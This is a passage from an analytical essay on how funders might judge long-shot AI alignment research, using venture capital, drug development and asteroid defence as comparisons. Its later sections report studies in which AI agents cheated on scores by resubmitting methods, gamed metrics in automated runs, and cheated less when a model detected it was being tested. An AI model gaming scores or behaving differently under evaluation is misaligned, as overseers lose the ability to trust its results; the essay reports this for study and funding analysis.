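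If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the grant saves 160,000 lives on average, compared with 250 for $1 million of bednets. If all four chances were halved, the grant would still save 10,000. But Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate is that $1 billion has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A proportional share for $1 million is 1 in 100 million, so the grant would save 80 lives on average, fewer than the bednets. Whether the grant saves more lives than bednets therefore depends on which defensible guesses we use, even without counting future generations.

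Some people instead estimate the whole field's effect first, then work out what one more person adds. NunoSempere prefers this because one researcher's chance of making the difference is too small to picture. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, with each new person adding less than the one before. With 350 people already in the field, one more career would cut the risk by 49 in a million. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) counts about 1,100 people, which would lower the figure to 16 in a million, or 1 in 63,000.

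That is close to the example's 1 in 50,000, but the agreement means little. The formula implies that the first 350 people had already cut the risk by ten percentage points, which nobody has shown.

### Jet engines, elections and asteroids

Ordinary safety work may be a better precedent than investment for probabilities this small. Lewis argues that risks of at least one in a million should not raise concerns about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely guard against them and others consider this prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote can be below one in a million, yet few people regard voting as a case of Pascal's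 mugging.

These cases resemble alignment research in ways that start-ups don't. A safety inspector, for example, tries to prevent a disaster, receives no share of the value saved, and usually contributes a small part of a joint effort.

But aviation differs in how often the risk recurs. A precaution that prevents one crash per million flights will save about ten aircraft over ten million flights, so the industry can be almost certain that it works. The time required also differs, since voting takes an hour or so, while an alignment researcher may spend a whole career on a 16 in a million chance. One commenter on Lewis's essay adds that everyday precautions are more likely to matter than they appear. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1%, so habitually wearing a seat belt has a fair chance of mattering, even though wearing one on a single trip does not.

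Asteroid defence is the closest match, since it guards against a single catastrophe that no human has witnessed. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth less than once every 100 million years. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, according to Greaves and MacAskill. They calculate that finding the remaining giants, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion, would save only 0.00003 lives per $100 if 10^14 people are still to come. Bednets save about 800 times as many lives for the same money, so taking tiny risks seriously doesn't mean paying to remove all of them.

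Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by counting asteroids and tracking their orbits. In a comment on Lewis's essay, Richard Chappell argues that this kind of evidence separates a reasonable long shot from a Pascal's mugging. In his view, a one in a trillion chance can be worth acting on if it comes from a well-tested model, but a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The chance that an alignment grant prevents a catastrophe is much closer to a guess. Lewis accepts the concern but would reduce the estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then act on the result.

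Ignoring all probabilities below a fixed cut-off creates problems of its own. Suppose a funder can either save 1,000 lives for certain or accept a 99% chance of saving 2,000. Most people would take the gamble. Suppose the offer is then repeated, each time doubling the lives and cutting the chance by 1% of its current value. After about 2,060 rounds, the chance is one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every way of treating such sequences has at least one of three unwelcome consequences. A funder who accepts every step gives up saving 1,000 lives for certain in exchange for a tiny chance of saving far more. A funder who stops somewhere must hold that no gain, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability. The third possibility is to accept that one option can be better than a second, and the second better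 than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Lewis avoids part of this problem by saying only where the worry does not apply and leaving open what to do at far longer odds. His examples extend the argument from precedent, which covered odds of a few per cent, to odds of about one in a million, but mostly for measurable risks and precautions that take little money or effort.

### When research makes things worse

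A shareholder in a failed start-up can lose no more than the price of the shares. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* applies the lessons of venture capital to giving and compares the search for good projects to prospecting for gold, where most places contain none. A commenter objected that a prospector can't find a negative amount of gold, but a philanthropist can accidentally make an existential catastrophe more likely. This risk makes alignment research a worse bet than its chance of success alone suggests.

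Mines and drugs can also injure people who never agreed to the risk, but a drug company has to test a drug for safety before selling it, and a bad mine does not threaten everyone on Earth.

Critics say alignment research could do harm in several ways. In a comment on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens says that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. NunoSempere points out that the rationality community, an online movement with close ties to AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he isn't sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, commented under Hazem's post that even worthless research does damage by taking up attention, and that exaggerated results feed false hope. He thinks the whole difficulty is having a positive effect at all. That seems too strong a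 claim about a failed theory that hardly anyone reads, but harm is a serious concern for work that companies use or advertise.

A grant might also cause a catastrophe. If that would be as bad as preventing one is good, the grant breaks even only if its chance of preventing a catastrophe exceeds its chance of causing one by at least the cost divided by the payoff. For the $1 million grant in the example, that margin is only 1 in 32 million, so whether the grant is worthwhile depends almost entirely on which chance is larger. With a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 60,000 chance of causing one, the grant saves about 27,000 lives on average. If the chance of causing one is instead 1 in 40,000, the result is a net loss of 40,000 lives on average.

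Another comment on Hazem's post quotes default values from a calculator by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Under these defaults, a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. The project therefore has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. Ignoring cost, it is worth doing unless the harm would be more than about 2.3 times as large as the benefit. The values are placeholders for quantities a funder would need to estimate.

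When nobody can estimate these chances, a commenter on Lewis's essay suggests treating an argument for an action as a Pascal's mugging, and ignoring it, if it supports the opposite action equally well. By that test, a funder should reject an agenda if nobody can explain why it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, however large the promised payoff.

Dickens thinks researchers should have done more theoretical work that doesn't directly help companies sell AI. A theoretical long shot such as ARC's may be less likely to succeed than research that improves current products, but it is probably also less likely to speed up the development of dangerous systems.

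## Feedback during the bet and records of past bets

Investors in all three fields wait a long time for a final result, just as alignment researchers have to wait for superhuman AI. A venture fund runs for about ten years and often pays out little cash until near the end. A drug usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval. S&P Global puts the average time from discovering a deposit to opening a mine at 16 years, not counting the years of searching. If broadly superhuman AI arrives within 16 years, alignment funders may learn how their bet turned out before a copper deposit found today becomes a working mine.

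Investors get results from smaller tests well before the final outcome, while they can still stop paying. Alignment funders need early tests even more, because the final result may come too late to act on. A company whose drug fails can try another one, but a developer that discovers its superhuman system has the wrong aims may be unable to correct it.

### What an early test is worth

In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. It loses $10 on average (0.01 × $10,000 − $110), so an investor should turn it down.

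Now suppose that a test can pick out the one project in ten that has a 10% chance of success, and that the other nine have no chance. A project that passes is worth $890 on average (0.1 × $10,000 − $110). Since only one in ten passes, testing a project is worthwhile if the test costs less than $89. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor avoids spending $110 on each project that is certain to fail.

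The value depends on how well the test separates good projects, meaning those that would turn out to be worth $10,000, from bad ones. The first row of this table is the original example, and the other rows change only the test.

| Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Chance of success after passing | Most that the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 10% | $89 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.9% | $57 |
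| 100% | 90% | 1.1% | $0.89 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | $0 |

The test in the last row passes projects at random. A project that passes still has a 1% chance of success and loses $10 on average, so the investor should turn the project down whether or not it passes, and money spent on the test is wasted. The test in the third row never rejects a good project, but it is nearly useless because it also passes almost all the bad ones.

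In this example, a bad project that passes costs the investor only $110. A safety test that passes a bad method can do more damage, because a developer may then release a dangerous system. If each bad project that passed did even $1 of harm to other people, the harm would cancel all the value of the third test.

### Paying in stages

Venture investors use this logic in staged funding, where they release money in rounds. According to Kerr and colleagues, investors try to match each round to one uncertainty, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy the product.

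A research agenda with several necessary ingredients could work the same way. Suppose an agenda has four, like ARC's plan, and each costs $10 million to attempt and has an independent 50% chance of working out. Funding all four at once costs $40 million for a 6.25% chance of success. A funder who attempts them in turn and stops at the first failure spends $18.75 million on average for the same chance. The payoff needed to break even falls from $640 million to $300 million. If the ingredients cost the same but have different odds, the funder should start with the one least likely to work out. However, four attempts in a row take longer than four at once, which matters if there is a deadline.

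Staged funding works only if the funder is willing to stop funding a project. Kerr and colleagues report that some of the best venture firms are among the most likely to abandon projects. Large corporations find this harder, partly because managers' careers depend on the projects they run. Venture firms often bring in a new investor at each round, so that someone with no stake in the earlier decision evaluates the company. An alignment funder could copy this cheaply by asking an outsider to decide whether to renew a grant.

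A good project can also run out of money between stages. Biotechnology firms have some protection because they can sell a project after a successful early experiment. Kerr and colleagues describe a drug whose chance of becoming a blockbuster rises from 0.1% to 5% after a first experiment. A larger company will pay for that 5% chance because it can check the science and a patent protects the result. An alignment group with a promising early result has few possible backers, and they may not be able to tell how promising it is. A test that outsiders can repeat would help such a group find another backer if its original funder lost interest.

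### Fields where the cheap test is missing

Venture capital has mostly avoided industries that have no cheap test to predict the final result. Kerr and colleagues describe how investors put large sums into solar power and biofuels, then learned that these technologies have to be proven in full-size plants. Most of those investors moved to energy software and other projects that were cheaper to test. The social value of clean energy had not fallen, so a lack of private investors is poor evidence that a field isn't worth funding.

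Better tools can make it cheaper to test a design. TerraPower, a nuclear start-up, would once have had to spend several billion dollars building a reactor to find out whether its design worked. Its engineers can now simulate the inside of the reactor on a supercomputer and fix many problems before construction.

Experiments on today's AI models might do the same for alignment. But a reactor simulation is useful because physicists understand the processes well enough to calculate what a full-size reactor will do. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's behaviour changes as it becomes far more capable.

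Parts of a long-shot agenda may be testable. If a network is small and a behaviour is fairly common, researchers can run the network many times, count how often the behaviour occurs, and compare the result with ARC's estimate. A good match would support one part of ARC's plan, but not the rest.

### Progress on failures that researchers can measure

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of test: fixed sets of questions and tasks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. All three show how existing systems behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that each has weaknesses.

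Progress on such tests can be fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known failures in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the model's work is scored).

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score was the percentage of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed, combined across three to five benchmarks. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best method for each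 failure closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking).

The improvements were probably real, at least for these models. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly worked in longer conversations with an AI auditor. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues did not report any of those methods as a winner.

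The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores is also probably due partly to luck.

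For a funder, half an hour of training on one chip is close to the ideal cheap test, but it shows only whether a method reduces a known failure in a current model. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time, which would make each test slow and expensive. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

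### From today's models to more capable ones

One of their experiments more closely resembled the problem of controlling a more capable system. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap in an audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

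That is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. However, the two models were almost equally capable, with scores of 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. A system far more capable than its trainers might fail in ways they could not recognise in an audit.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns about relying on this kind of evidence one generation at a time. Developers might use AI agents to test each new generation of agents, then gradually hand over more of the research. The paper argues that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. In terms of the $110 example, the tests would pass too many bad methods, and each mistake could be extremely harmful.

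People may not notice when a score stops measuring what they care about. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The agents also tended to raise the score in ways that missed the purpose of the task. Three case studies can't show how common the problem is, but they show that people may need to do a lot of work to check the results of a test that is easy to run.

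Drug companies face a similar gap between animals and people, but they can measure it because they have tested thousands of drugs in both. Most drugs that look good in animals later fail. Alignment researchers can't measure how well tests on current models predict the behaviour of superhuman ones, because they have results only for current models.

### When a model recognises the test

A drug has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, evidence from inside the model indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. Anthropic published little about how those choices changed, so readers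 can't tell from the 43% whether the audits made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. Contrary to what one might expect, all six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands an artificial task may fail it for reasons that rarely come up in real use.

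peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a case in which a hint made a model look better. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. It fits the findings of Hsu and Arnesen fairly well, since the added line hints at what the test is for.

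The same line had barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This suggests that the effect of being tested varies between models. If researchers measured it in one model and used that figure to adjust their results for the next, the adjustment could be badly wrong.

### Judging a proposal before anyone has tried it

Many long-shot agendas are too undeveloped for any of these tests, so funders must rely on experts' opinions of the proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied how consistent such opinions are. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

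Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made with strong confidence. In the transcripts, the most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was a different expectation about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21% of cases the researchers gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

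To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher saw a difference of at least two points. They estimate that other experts would agree with that researcher on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. Even the 77% estimate overstates how well grantmakers would do, because they also have to make less clear choices.

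Ten researchers is a small sample, and they worked quickly. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which matches the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe. A funder considering a grant of several million dollars would take much longer and could question the applicants. More time might improve agreement, but the benchmark measures only agreement, and nobody carried out the 135 projects to find out which were better.

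Other parts of AI research have better data. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with a record of which idea in each pair did better on a benchmark. That was enough to train a model to predict the better idea and check its predictions against the recorded results. The 1,601 attempts by Chen's agents could become a similar record for methods that reduce known failures in small models, though it would be much less useful for judging an agenda meant for systems that don't exist yet.

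### How past results can mislead

A base rate is accurate only if the analyst follows every past bet in the group to the end, which is often the hardest part of estimating it.

*The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (Cochrane, 2004) examines how measured returns are distorted when records leave out failures. An outsider can measure the return on a start-up only when it raises more money, lists on a stock market or is bought. These events are more likely if the company has done well, so the average recorded return is higher than the true average. In an extreme case, if start-ups went public as soon as their value had grown tenfold and no other returns were recorded, every recorded return would be tenfold, however badly the other start-ups did.

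Some of the missing information can be recovered from timing. In the tenfold example, if 10% of companies go public within a year, the best tenth must have grown at least tenfold in that year. Cochrane applied this idea to real data with a statistical model in which a company is more likely to get a new valuation as its value rises and more likely to close as that value falls. He looked for the average return and the spread of returns that best explained when companies raised money, went public, closed or stayed private.

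Cochrane used logarithms of returns, which describe the typical company better because a few huge winners affect them less. Before the correction, the mean log return up to a sale or stock market listing was 108%, which means money multiplied by about 2.9. After the correction, it was 15% a year, which means money multiplied by about 1.16 each year. The correction is smaller than it looks because the first figure covers the whole period up to the sale or listing, while the second covers one year. At the corrected rate, it would take about seven years to reach 108%.

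The ordinary average fell from 698% to 59% a year, with the same change of period. Even 59% is very high because it includes the full effect of the few huge winners. It is also the return on companies before venture managers take their fees. The correction shows how far off an estimate can be when it uses only cases with a recorded price, though it doesn't make start-ups a bad investment.

Survival can distort a record in other ways. Cochrane mentions research on all of one venture firm's investments, including its failures. This avoids most of the survivorship bias, but the firm itself had survived long enough to be studied. A list of existing alignment groups would have the same weakness, because it would omit groups that gave up early.

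An analyst also has to choose the right outcome to count, because failure rates alone can make the more successful group look worse. Kerr and colleagues compared start-ups that venture capitalists had backed between 1986 and 1997 with similar companies without venture funding. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors employed two thirds as many as theirs had. The matching was simple, and venture capitalists may have picked better companies, so the difference may not all be due to their money.

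### Good records do not identify the winners

Even an accurate base rate for a group doesn't show which members will succeed. At the venture firm where partners' scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with returns, the companies that did extremely well had received similar scores to those that failed or did moderately well. In a separate sample of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation below 0.1.

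These investors had experience, a long industry record and a strong financial motive, yet they could barely rank the companies they chose. Alignment funders have less evidence to judge by, so they should probably put little weight on small differences between the agendas on their shortlist.

The venture firm could do well anyway because it held many companies and kept funding the ones that made progress. It used its records to decide how many bets to make and how large a winner had to be. An alignment funder can't work out even those numbers from past cases, because nobody has finished the task.

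### Substitutes for a record

One substitute is the success rate of another field. It is hard to choose which field to use, and estimates within a single field can differ widely. The two estimates for drug projects that start before human trials are about 4% and 0.2%. A funder who treats an alignment agenda as a typical early drug project could therefore need a payoff of either 25 or 500 times the cost. Another field's rate is most useful as a check on confidence. If projects at a similar stage elsewhere rarely succeed, a researcher who claims a 50% chance of success should be able to explain why their project is different.

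The history of alignment research is too short to narrow the range of plausible success rates. Suppose researchers had tried and abandoned 20 agendas without solving the problem. If each agenda had a 1% chance of success, all 20 would fail 82% of the time. At 5% they would all fail 36% of the time, and at 10%, 12% of the time. The failures would be some evidence for the lower rates, but they wouldn't rule out any of the three.

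A forecaster who has often given events a 5% chance can check whether about one in 20 of them happened. If the events happened 10% of the time, 100 forecasts would produce about ten hits instead of five, usually enough to reveal the error. But questions that resolve within a year or two are mostly about familiar kinds of event, such as elections or company sales. A good record on these is only weak evidence of skill at judging whether an unfinished theory will apply to superhuman AI.

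Estimates from the people running a project need extra caution. Cochrane cites surveys in which venture investors discounted expected profits by 35% to 50% a year, far more than the returns they later earned. At 40% a year, a dollar expected in five years is valued at 19 cents today. One possible reason for such high rates is that the "expected" profits were what a company would earn if everything went to plan. Investors can learn how much to discount such plans by comparing them with later results, but nobody can yet do this for a researcher's estimate that an alignment agenda has a 5% chance of success.

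Reviews of past grants are more directly relevant. They can reveal whether a group keeps its promises and reports bad results honestly, though not whether an agenda will work.

Combining several opinions reduces random errors but not shared ones, and choosing the agenda with the highest estimate tends to select one whose chances are overestimated. Suppose 20 agendas each have a 5% chance of success, but reviewers' mistakes make their estimates range from 1% to 15%. A funder who picks the agenda with the highest estimate will expect a 15% chance and get 5%. This is the same problem as picking the best of 150 noisy scores, except that Chen and colleagues could test their winning methods again.

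### What a stated 5% is worth

Without a record of past bets, an estimate that a project has a 5% chance of success is mostly a summary of someone's reasons. It can still guide a decision, especially if the grant would also be worthwhile at 1%. But if the grant is worthwhile at 5% and not at 3%, the decision depends on estimating the odds more precisely than anyone can.

The reasons behind the estimated chance of success also determine whether a test could help. Suppose an agenda costs $100 million, has a 5% chance of success, and would be worth $1.8 billion to the funder if it succeeded. It is worth $90 million on average, so funding it loses $10 million on average. Now suppose the 5% reflects doubt about one central idea, which has a 50% chance of being sound. The agenda has a 10% chance of success if the idea is sound and no chance otherwise. A test that settled whether the idea is sound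 would be worth up to $40 million, because half the time the funder would go on to back an agenda worth, on average, $80 million more than it costs.

If the 5% estimate comes instead from many small uncertainties that only the finished system could resolve, no early test is worth much, and the funder should turn the agenda down at that price. Two researchers can therefore give the same 5% estimate and warrant different funding decisions. A funder should ask each of them what result in the next year or so would change the estimate, and how much it would cost to get.
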